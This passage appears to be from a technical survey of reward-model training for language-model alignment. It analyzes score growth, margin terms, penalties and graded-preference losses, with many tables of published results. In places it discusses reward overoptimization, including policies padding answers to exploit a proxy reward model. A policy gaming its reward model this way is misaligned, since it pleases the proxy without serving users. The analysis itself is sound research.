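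Whether gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction depends on how quickly the loss approaches zero for large gaps. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that it does for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the gap, including the logistic loss. The result holds for linear networks of any depth, but not for losses that fall more slowly.

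A reward model's scores can grow without its ranking of responses getting worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes late training as mostly increasing the length of w while slowly rotating its direction, and the rotation can be useful. Predictors with large margins tend to generalize well, according to the theory summarized in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can therefore help even while the validation loss rises. In that case the model ranks responses better but becomes overconfident. Best-of-N benefits from the better ranking and is unaffected by the overconfidence, whereas for a policy trained at a fixed β, the larger scores make the KL penalty weaker in effect.

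These theorems describe very long training of linear models. Developers often make only a few passes over the data, and they usually train the whole language model along with the head, so scores can also grow through changes in the hidden states.

### Where the growth occurs

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, split the score into three factors:

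r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths (norms) of the head's weights and the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. The score gap splits in the same way:

Δr = ‖w‖ · ‖h_c − h_r‖ · cos ψ_Δ,

where ψ_Δ is the angle between the head and the difference vector. A gap can therefore grow because the head gets longer, because the two hidden states move apart, or because their difference lines up better with the head.

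The norm of the head hardly changes in training. It starts near 1 because of the head's random initial weights, and it stayed within about 2% of 1 in four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained with four random seeds. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the size of the head's gradient, σ(−Δr) · ‖h_c − h_r‖. Early in training the hidden states lie close together, so ‖h_c − h_r‖ is small, and later σ(−Δr) shrinks as the score gaps widen.

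The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. One pass over 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 updates, and the learning rate never exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update. With warm-up and decay, that adds up to about 0.001 per weight. A typical head weight starts at about 0.02, so the head could not have grown much, whatever its gradient was.

In both 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance ‖h_c − h_r‖ between the hidden states of the two responses rose throughout the single pass over the data. The distances also became more spread out, with a long tail of pairs very far apart.

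Hong and colleagues focus on a related but different quantity, the variation in the norm ‖h‖ between responses. They argue that too much variation is a major cause of what they call overoptimization, meaning that a reward model improves on data like its training set but stagnates or gets worse on unseen prompts and responses. This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Their hypothesis comes from work on image classifiers, which can become overconfident when the size of their outputs keeps growing.

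The measured norms do not fit this explanation well. In Hong and colleagues' plots, the norms lie between about 174 and 186 for the Qwen model and between about 91 and 93 for the Llama model. If these ranges describe individual responses, Llama's norms vary by only about 2%, which at a fixed angle would change a score of 5 to about 5.1. However, the distances between paired hidden states reach into the tens, and vectors of nearly equal length can only be that far apart if they point in different directions. Most of the growth in the gaps therefore comes from the directions of the hidden states, with little from the variation in their norms.

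### Updates that depend on distance

The distance between hidden states affects how strongly each pair influences training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that the size of the update from one pair is at most

(1 − σ(Δr)) · k · ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where k depends on the head and on how smoothly the hidden states respond to changes in the model's weights. The first factor is the prediction error. The last is the distance, and for the head alone the update is exactly the error times the distance. Suppose a model gives both responses the same score in each of two pairs, so its error is 0.5 on both. If the hidden states are 5 apart in one pair and 40 apart in the other, the head's updates have sizes 2.5 and 20.

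A refusal and a harmful answer might form a distant pair, while two programs that differ in one faulty line might form a close one. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by prediction error, gradients still grew with distance within each group. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in four categories, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε), where μ is a running average of the distance across recent batches and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Close pairs gain weight and distant pairs lose it, while the average weight stays near 1. Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two base models and two training sets of 80,000 pairs. These are the RewardBench accuracies in percent:

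| Base model and training data | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

The gains were largest on reasoning pairs, as expected from the analysis, and on pairs whose hidden states lay close together. Without the running average, the Gemma model's average on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.78, lower than with the ordinary loss, because the typical distance drifts during training. Normalizing the hidden states before the head left the average at 72.25, since it does not equalize the distances between pairs.

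NormBT could do harm on carelessly labeled data, because it gives extra weight to pairs of nearly identical responses. If neither response is really better, the label is close to random.

Xie and colleagues also ran best-of-N on 1,000 prompts with N up to 402, or about 5 nats of KL divergence. They trained Gemma-based proxies on Unified-Feedback and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on the full collection. The proxy trained with NormBT reached higher gold scores than those trained with the ordinary loss or with variants that used margin terms or label smoothing. Because best-of-N ignores scale, the improvement must come from better ranking. However, the proxy and gold models learned from the same collection, so they may share some of its errors. The experiment also included no reinforcement learning.

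NormBT doesn't limit the size of the scores. Multiplying each pair's loss by a positive weight still leaves a separable training set with no finite best scale.

### The sum-to-zero penalty

Hong and colleagues added a penalty on the scores themselves. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR) adds λ times the square of the mean score in a batch B to the ordinary loss:

penalty = [ (1 / 2|B|) · Σ r ]²,

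where the sum runs over all 2|B| chosen and rejected responses. They intended it to restrain scores of extreme size and thereby the variation in hidden-state norms.

The derivative of this formula with respect to any single score is r̄/|B|, where r̄ is the mean score of the batch, so it is the same for every response in the batch. In the May 2025 preprint, which carries the conference proceedings' footer, Hong and colleagues instead print a gradient proportional to each response's own score, r(x, y)/|B|. That is the gradient of a different penalty, half the sum of the squared scores divided by |B|. The abstract in the published proceedings describes the penalty as making the scores in each batch sum to zero, which matches the squared-mean formula.

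Penalizing the squared mean of the scores has a very different effect from penalizing the average of their squares. If a batch has two pairs, one scored 50 and −50 and the other 40 and −40, the mean score is zero, so the squared mean is also zero even though the scores are large. The average of the squared scores is 2,050.

Since the squared mean moves the chosen and rejected scores by the same amount, it puts no direct pressure on the gap between them. It acts on each pair's midpoint, the average of its two scores. For batches of randomly chosen pairs, the expected penalty is

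(overall mean score)² + (variance of the midpoints across pairs) / |B|.

The penalty therefore removes an offset shared by all scores and weakly limits how much the midpoints vary between prompts. With λ = 10⁻³ and batches of 128, the variance of the midpoints has a weight of about 1/128,000. If the scores average −8 and the midpoints have a standard deviation of 5, the offset adds 0.064 to the loss and the variation adds 0.0002.

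Both quantities come from per-prompt offsets, which don't affect the ideal policy. The penalty can still change the model's rankings indirectly, since the same weights produce the midpoints and the gaps. But its direct effect on hidden-state norms must be small. A score of 5 accounts for only 0.14 of a hidden state's length of 92, so pushing it to zero would barely shorten the hidden state.

Hong and colleagues found that the norms varied much less when they used their penalty. The formulas alone cannot explain why. Either the indirect effects are large, or the code implements the printed gradient instead of the printed penalty. Checking their released code could settle this.

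### A plain penalty on squared scores

A penalty on the mean squared score does what Hong and colleagues describe, because it pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. It also gives a separable training set a finite best scale. For a pair that the model can score freely, the lowest loss is at scores of Δr/2 and −Δr/2, whose mean square is Δr²/4. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives σ(−Δr) = λΔr/2. If the label is always the same, the gap stops growing here:

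| λ | Largest gap | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.8 | 99.96% |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 89% |

At λ = 0.001 the penalty barely changes the score gap for pairs with real disagreement. A pair with a 75% win rate keeps a gap of about 1.10, while the best gap for a 99% pair shrinks from 4.6 to 4.4. Like label smoothing, which sets a finite target for the gap, the penalty mostly affects pairs on which the model is very confident.

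A penalty on squared scores also pulls the midpoints towards zero, which policy training does not require. Developers can center scores without retraining the reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds a constant to each prompt's scores so that they average roughly zero, which is meant to make policy training more stable across prompts. This leaves the gaps between scores for the same prompt unchanged.

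### Ceilings, normalization and boosting

Hong and colleagues compared their penalty with three other changes to the loss. Two of them limit the score gap or remove its scale, and the third enlarges it.

The hinge loss is max(0, m − Δr). Once a pair's score gap Δr reaches the margin m, its loss and gradient are both zero, so training stops widening the gap. The hinge loss also makes scores poorly calibrated, because the gap with the lowest expected loss is m whether people prefer a response 55% or 95% of the time. If they prefer it at a rate q above 50%, each extra point of gap lowers the expected loss by 2q − 1 below m and raises it by 1 − q above m.

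The normalized loss divides the gap by √(r_c² + r_r²), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, before applying −log σ. Multiplying both scores by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't encourage the scores to grow or determine their scale. The ratio cannot exceed √2, so the predicted probability cannot exceed about 80%. The ratio reaches √2 only when r_c = −r_r, so the loss also pushes each pair's midpoint toward zero.

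The boosted loss adds −log σ(r_c) − log σ(−r_r) to the ordinary loss. These terms push chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below zero, which widens the gap between them. For a pair with a 75% win rate, the boosted loss is lowest at a gap of 1.51, compared with 1.10 for the ordinary loss, so the model predicts a win rate of 82%. Hong and colleagues expected the boosted loss to do worse than the ordinary loss.

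### Seen and unseen prompts and responses

They trained all the reward models on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from 17 language models, with two responses per prompt. ArmoRM, another reward model, served as the gold model and decided which response won. The four test sets differed in whether the prompts and the models that wrote the responses had appeared in training:

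- In-domain: the training prompts, with two further responses from the 17 models.
- Unseen prompts: new prompts, with responses from the 17 models.
- Unseen responses: the training prompts, with responses from four other models (Gemma, OLMo, SmolLM and Mistral).
- Both unseen: new prompts, with responses from the four other models.

They measured accuracy on the in-domain set. On the others, which have four responses per prompt, they used Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The results for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with λ = 10⁻³ for the sum-to-zero penalty, were:

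| Loss | In-domain accuracy | Unseen prompts (τ) | Unseen responses (τ) | Both unseen (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.848 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| Hinge | 0.846 | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Normalized | 0.816 | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Boosted | 0.838 | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| Sum-to-zero | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |

The sum-to-zero model had the highest τ on every unseen test set for all four base models, but the gains were modest. With both prompts and responses unseen, its τ rose by 0.022, which means about 1.1 percentage points more pairs were in the right order. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, τ rose by only 0.0007. Responses from unfamiliar models lowered τ by more than any of these losses raised it. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the ordinary loss, τ was 0.705 on unseen prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models.

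The boosted loss did worse than the ordinary loss for every base model, as Hong and colleagues predicted. The hinge loss, which puts a firm ceiling on the training gaps, did better than the ordinary loss on unseen responses for the two Llama models but worse for the two Qwen models. The normalized loss, which removes the incentive for scores to grow, did worst everywhere. Hong and colleagues conclude from this that the size of the hidden state carries useful information and should be restrained only mildly. But the sum-to-zero penalty did best without directly limiting any gap, so how strictly a loss limits score growth does not predict how well the model ranks unfamiliar responses.

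Any such limit also applies directly only to responses in the training set. Even if a hinge loss or a squared penalty keeps all training gaps below 4, the model may still give a much higher score to an unusual response that the policy finds later.

### The trade-off on RM-Bench

For a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained Llama reward models with 8 billion parameters on the Skywork preference data. They evaluated them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers separately from their correctness. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the correct answer does. Accuracy in percent changed with the strength of the penalty:

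| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty gained 7.9 points on the hard pairs but lost 6.5 on the easy ones and 1.5 on the normal ones, so overall accuracy did not change. The ordinary model chose the elaborate wrong answer in slightly more than half of the hard pairs. The penalty seems to have reduced the influence of style, which helps when style is misleading and hurts when it points to the correct answer.

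Such a trade may still be worthwhile for policy training, because a policy can easily learn to write in an elaborate style. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by RM-Bench's developers that hard accuracy correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy, while easy accuracy has almost no correlation with it.

The λ = 0 row is the Skywork team's published model, which Hong and colleagues did not train, so its differences from the other rows may partly reflect a different training recipe. A different recipe cannot explain the steady rise among the penalized models, from 47.9% to 55.7% on the hard pairs as λ grew a hundredfold.

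The same caveat applies to Hong and colleagues' measurement of effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the hidden states use. The Skywork model's effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the penalized model's was about 33.5 on both. They interpret the Skywork model's increase as a sign that it overfitted to its training data.

### Policies trained against the penalized models

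Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, one trained with the ordinary loss and one with the penalty. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses per prompt and compares each score with the average score of the others. They sampled two responses per prompt, so any offset shared by both scores canceled, as in P3O. If the penalty improved the policy, it must have changed the gaps between scores or their ranking.

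With the penalized model, the gold reward kept rising over five epochs. With the ordinary model, it leveled off in the second half of training, without the clear decline that Gao and colleagues had found. KL divergence also jumped to about 7.5 nats when proxy reward first rose with the ordinary model, whereas with the penalized model proxy reward rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

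These runs do not satisfy the equal-KL rule. Hong and colleagues plotted the proxy reward against KL divergence but the gold reward against training epochs, so policies compared at the same epoch may have had different KL divergences. They also used β = 0.05 for both reward models without matching the scale of the scores. With β this low, how long and how fast each policy was trained determined where it ended up.

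In the final experiment, they trained a policy of the same size against the Skywork model and against their own 8-billion-parameter model with λ = 10⁻³. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model and the win rate is adjusted for length:

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
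| Trained against the Skywork model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained against the penalized model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract reports a 7% relative increase in win rate, but the absolute difference is 0.61 percentage points, or about five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which is too small to show that one policy is better. The drop in response length is more substantial. Responses were on average 39% shorter than in the Skywork run, with no loss in win rate, which suggests that the policy had less to gain from padding its answers.

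During training, the average reward from the Skywork model moved between about −11 and −5, and that from the penalized model between about −1 and 1. The offset has no effect under RLOO, but at the same β, a narrower range makes the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards its starting point, relatively stronger. The shorter responses could therefore come from the sum-to-zero penalty, the different training recipe, or the relatively stronger KL penalty.

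## Margin terms and graded preferences in the pairwise loss

Penalties on score size hold the gaps between responses down, whereas a margin term pushes them apart. It is a number m that the training loss subtracts from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(Δr − m).

With a margin of m = 3, a pair whose chosen response scores 3 points higher still has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores under the ordinary loss. Some developers add a margin term to separate good and bad responses more firmly. Others add one so that the score gap reflects annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen response is.

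### What a fixed margin term does to the gaps

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p. Whichever response wins a comparison counts as the chosen one, so the margin term raises the loss for both outcomes. With Δr as the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂, the expected loss is

−p · log σ(Δr − m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δr − m).

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the expected loss is lowest where

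p · σ(m − Δr) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δr).

Let u = e^Δr and k = e^(−m). The two sigmoids become 1/(1 + ku) and 1/(1 + k/u), and the condition turns into a quadratic equation,

(1 − p) · k · u² − (2p − 1) · u − p · k = 0,

with the positive solution

u = [2p − 1 + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)k²)] / [2(1 − p)k].

Without a margin term, k = 1 and u equals p/(1 − p), the true odds. For p = 0.75 and m = 1, k is 0.368 and u is 5.94. The best gap is therefore log 5.94 = 1.78 instead of 1.10, and the predicted win rate is 86% instead of 75%. The same formula gives the other gaps in this table, with the predicted win rate in brackets:

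| True win rate | No margin term | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 55% | 0.20 (55%) | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 75% | 1.10 (75%) | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99.4%) |

A positive margin term thus widens every gap except at an exact tie, and the model becomes overconfident. Training a policy at β = 1 then multiplies the odds of the better response in the 75% pair by 5.9 instead of 3.

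A single temperature cannot fully undo this, because the margin term stretches narrow gaps by a larger factor than wide ones. At m = 1, the factors are 1.84 for the 55% pair, 1.62 for the 75% pair and 1.41 for the 90% pair. Dividing all gaps by 1.62 corrects the 75% pair and leaves only small errors in the other two, at 56% and 87%. At m = 3, the temperature that corrects the 75% pair leaves the other two at 61% and 82%.

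The best gaps in the table are also inconsistent with each other. Take three responses A, B and C, where A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores match all three rates, since 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20. With m = 1, the best gaps are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10, but the first two add up to 3.56. No set of scores gives all three gaps, so training produces a compromise.

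All of this assumes that the labels vary. If the same response wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without a margin term. Training therefore keeps widening the gap past m, whereas with the hinge loss it stops once the gap reaches m. For large gaps the loss is close to e^m · e^(−Δr), so the margin term only gives the pair more weight, about 20 times as much at m = 3. This is the same as a fixed offset to the gap, which becomes negligible as the gap grows without limit. The maximum-margin direction that Soudry and colleagues found should therefore stay the same, and on data the model can order perfectly, a margin term matters only early in training.

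### Margins from strength ratings

Meta's developers introduced the margin term to reward modeling with Llama 2, a 2023 language model. Their annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers tried margin terms of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these four grades. The Bradley–Terry model gives no reason to make "significantly better" worth 3 points or to space the grades equally.

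The ratings are noisy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators per pair to choose a grade from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Agreement on direction and strength together was moderate, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.489 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs with widely spread ratings, and dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, partly because the filter removes ratings that disagree. This left 6,766 training pairs.

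Wang and colleagues compared three losses on these pairs, with the rated strength (1, 2 or 3) as m. One was the ordinary loss and one was the margin loss. In the third, which they introduced as the scaled loss, the strength multiplies the loss from outside:

loss = −m · log σ(Δr).

Their table gives the value of each loss in eight typical cases. The last two columns here add the slope, which is how strongly the loss pushes the gap wider. The slope is σ(m − Δr) for the margin loss and m · σ(−Δr) for the scaled loss.

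| Score gap | Rated strength | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Push, margin | Push, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
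| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

In the fourth row, the model has the order right but the margin loss is still 2.13. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. That cannot happen for the pair itself, because the margin loss always pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's. The two losses differ mainly in how hard they push on each pair. The margin loss keeps pushing on pairs that are already well ordered, and its push never exceeds 1. The scaled loss nearly ignores well-ordered pairs and pushes up to three times as hard on badly misordered ones.

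The scaled loss also distorts calibration less. If a pair has the same strength whichever response wins, m cancels when the loss is minimized, and the best gap stays at log(p/(1 − p)). The gap shifts only when the strength depends on the winner. If y₁ wins 75% of the time with an average strength of 2, and y₂ wins the rest with a strength of 1, the fitted odds are 6 to 1, which again predicts an 86% win rate.

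They trained the reward models from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, in one version directly and in another starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. These are the RewardBench accuracies in percent:

| Loss | Trained directly | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin term added nothing in the first column and 0.3 points in the second. In the first column, it raised safety from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. The scaled loss leads by about a point. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score, so some of that lead may come from selecting on the test itself.

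They trained no policy against the ordinary or margin reward models, so they compared the models only on pairwise accuracy. Their best reward model, which adds a step that extrapolates the model's weights, scored the RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.65. This range alone is weak evidence of the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, which are what influence the policy.

### Margins from reward-model scores

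Strength ratings cost money, so some groups estimate the margin from reward model scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), for example, uses the average score gap across several reward models trained beforehand. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024), which uses "reward margin" to mean the score gap, starts with ratings and then replaces them with estimates. GPT-4 graded part of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues on a four-step scale like Llama 2's, and using the grades as margin terms raised accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

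Their own method needs no grades. It computes the average score gap μ in each training batch. A pair whose gap is below μ gets μ as its margin term, and a pair above it keeps the ordinary loss. They tested this with five base models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters on six preference datasets, training for one pass over each. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations, by a median of 0.7 points. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on the Anthropic data, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.4 points on average. Most of these gains are too small to trust individually, but gains in all 30 combinations are unlikely to be due to chance.

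The effect of this rule on the score scale depends on the data. Under the ordinary loss, a pair with a gap of 9 gets a gradient of magnitude only about 0.0001. If the batch average is 10, the adaptive loss gives the same pair σ(10 − 9) = 0.73, and every pair below the average gets at least 0.5, however large its gap. When the model can fit all its labels and training treats μ as a constant, the gradient therefore no longer fades as the gaps widen, so score growth doesn't slow down.

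The effect reverses when the model cannot fit the labels. Suppose every pair in the data has a true win rate of 75%, and the model gives them all a gap of the same size. The pairs below the batch average are then exactly the 25% in which the usual loser won. Only these get the margin term, so they push the gap down harder, and the best gap shrinks from 1.10 to about 0.99. In this example the margin increases the influence of mislabeled pairs, which Qin and colleagues expect it to reduce.

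They also treat wide score gaps as a sign of a good model, because their more accurate models had a higher average gap and a wider spread. But doubling all of a model's scores would double both the average gap and the spread without changing how it ranks any pair.

Finally, they ran best-of-N with N up to 256, using two policies and four reward models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the selected responses to 500 prompts. With the smaller policy, the win rate peaked at N = 64 for the 410-million-parameter reward model and at N = 8 for the 2.8-billion one, then leveled off or dropped slightly. The paper does not say what the selected responses competed against. It also describes no matching curves for reward models trained with the ordinary loss, so we can't tell how the margin affected the decline after the peak.

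### Act-Adaptive Margin

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, built reward models for role-play, in which a language model speaks as a fictional or famous character. Their Act-Adaptive Margin uses the fact that a reward model is a language model with an extra output. They keep the original output, which assigns a probability P(y | x) to any text, and set the margin for each pair to

M = log P(y_c | x) − log P(y_r | x),

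where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. A small additional training term (with weight 0.01) keeps the model able to generate text. Fang and colleagues interpret M as the model's confidence that the chosen response really is better, so that confident pairs get a larger margin and doubtful ones a smaller or negative one.

Substituting M into the loss shows that it is a different kind of quantity from a fixed margin term:

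Δr − M = [r(x, y_c) − log P(y_c | x)] − [r(x, y_r) − log P(y_r | x)].

This is the ordinary pairwise loss applied to r − log P. M changes sign when the two responses are swapped, so unlike a constant margin, it does not widen the gap for whichever response wins. For a given P, the best score is the ordinary Bradley–Terry score plus the log-probability of the response. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ 75% of the time. If the log-probability of y₁ is 2 nats higher than that of y₂, the best score gap is 3.10. If it is 2 nats lower, the best gap is −0.90, so the less popular response gets the higher score.

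The score gap then no longer gives the preference rate unless one subtracts M again. When a policy is trained on these scores, the added log-probability favors text to which the reward model assigns high probability. This might keep the policy away from odd responses with inflated scores, much as a KL penalty does. The printed formula also sums over tokens, so a long rejected response raises M whatever its quality, unless the code averages instead.

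With 4,600 to 4,900 expert-labeled pairs and a base model of 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5), the gains in agreement with human labels were large. Each figure averages a test set with familiar characters and one with new characters:

| Training | Consistency with the character's knowledge | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin M only | 65.0% | 61.5% |
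| Margin M and text-generation term | 68.6% | 66.4% |

The ordinary model was close to guessing on new characters (50.8% and 52.0%). A model that has learned so little from its labels can gain a lot from any sensible prior, and text probability may be one. With far more data (80,000 Skywork pairs), the gain on RewardBench was smaller, from 87.4% to 90.5%. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard pairs, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.1% overall but fell from 85.7% to 75.0% on the math pairs.

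Fang and colleagues measured policy quality by using the reward models to supply preferences for DPO and scoring the resulting models on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 3.25 before DPO, 3.26 with the ordinary reward model and 3.58 with the margin model. The 32-billion-parameter policy scored 3.31, 3.51 and 3.73. Standard DPO learns only which response in a pair is better, so the improvement shows that the margin model ordered the responses better. The experiment did not test how a policy would fare if it optimized the scores directly.

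### Do margin terms help?

Supporters of margins argue that the ordinary loss doesn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones, so the model learns which response is better but not by how much. They also argue that widely separated classes generalize better. This second argument comes from the theory of maximum-margin predictors, but a reward model can reach any gap by scaling up its scores, which doesn't improve the separation. A margin term can improve it only if something else limits the scale, such as short training or a low learning rate.

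The arguments against margin terms are that they lead to larger, overconfident scores, as the derivation shows, and that strength ratings are noisy. An error in a rating now changes the size of the score gap as well as its sign.

Some evidence on accuracy comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, who include a margin baseline with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following comparison of accuracy in percent:

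| Study | Source of the margin | Reward model | Test | Ordinary | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human ratings | 70 billion | RewardBench | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Qin and colleagues | Batch average | 7 billion | Mean of six datasets | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 billion | RewardBench | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 billion | JudgeBench | 66.8 | 66.2 |
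| Fang and colleagues | Text probability | 7 billion | RewardBench | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Added margin term, 400,000 pairs | 2 billion | RewardBench | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Added margin term, 40,000 pairs | 2 billion | RewardBench | 64.2 | 66.1 |

Margins improved accuracy slightly in these results, mostly for small models. Ratings from people or GPT-4o added less than a point in the larger models. The text-probability margin produced the largest gain, but it works by a different mechanism. The averages also leave out large changes in individual categories. With 40,000 pairs, the margin raised the Gemma model's reasoning score from 58.4 to 72.7 and lowered its safety score from 66.2 to 56.8.

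Accuracy does not show whether better ranking outweighs the wider reward gaps for a policy trained at a fixed β. Under best-of-N, where only the ranking matters, the margin variants that Xie and colleagues tested achieved lower gold reward than NormBT.

### A probability model for graded ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margin terms and scaling factors have no account of how people produce a grade. They replace them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model still computes a score gap Δr, but the gap now falls on a line that a set of thresholds divides into segments, one per grade. For grades from −3 to 3 there are six thresholds ζ, and the chance of a rating at or below a given grade is

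P(rating ≤ grade) = σ(ζ − Δr),

with ζ as the upper threshold of that grade. The chance of one particular grade is the difference between two such values. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability of the recorded grade and learns the thresholds along with the scores.

For example, with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a gap of 1.10, the model predicts "much better" with probability 13%, "better" with 27%, "slightly better" with 24%, "about equal" with 19%, and some preference for the other response with 17%. Among the ratings that pick a winner, the higher-scored response wins 79%, whereas σ(1.10) is 75%. The "about equal" grade accounts for the difference, so one cannot read the gap directly as a Bradley–Terry probability here either, but one can read it correctly using the thresholds, which the model has learned from data.

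Graded labels also limit the growth of some gaps. If annotators always rate a pair "slightly better", the ordinary loss and the margin loss both keep falling as the gap widens. The ordinal model's loss is lowest when the gap is midway between the two thresholds, at 1.0 in the example, because that label is most probable there.

However, the thresholds can move. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in its correct segment, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, just as scaling up the scores does in pairwise training on separable data. To counter this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. In their runs, the thresholds and scores kept growing at λ = 0 and settled at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. But the penalty does not act on the scores directly, and the top grade has no upper threshold.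 The loss on a pair that always gets "much better" therefore keeps falling as its score gap grows, and only the weights it shares with other pairs limit that gap.

They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with seven-step ratings. The comparison included the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels, which turn each grade into a preset preference probability. These are the average RewardBench accuracies in percent, with the version whose thresholds are symmetric around zero:

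| Base model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
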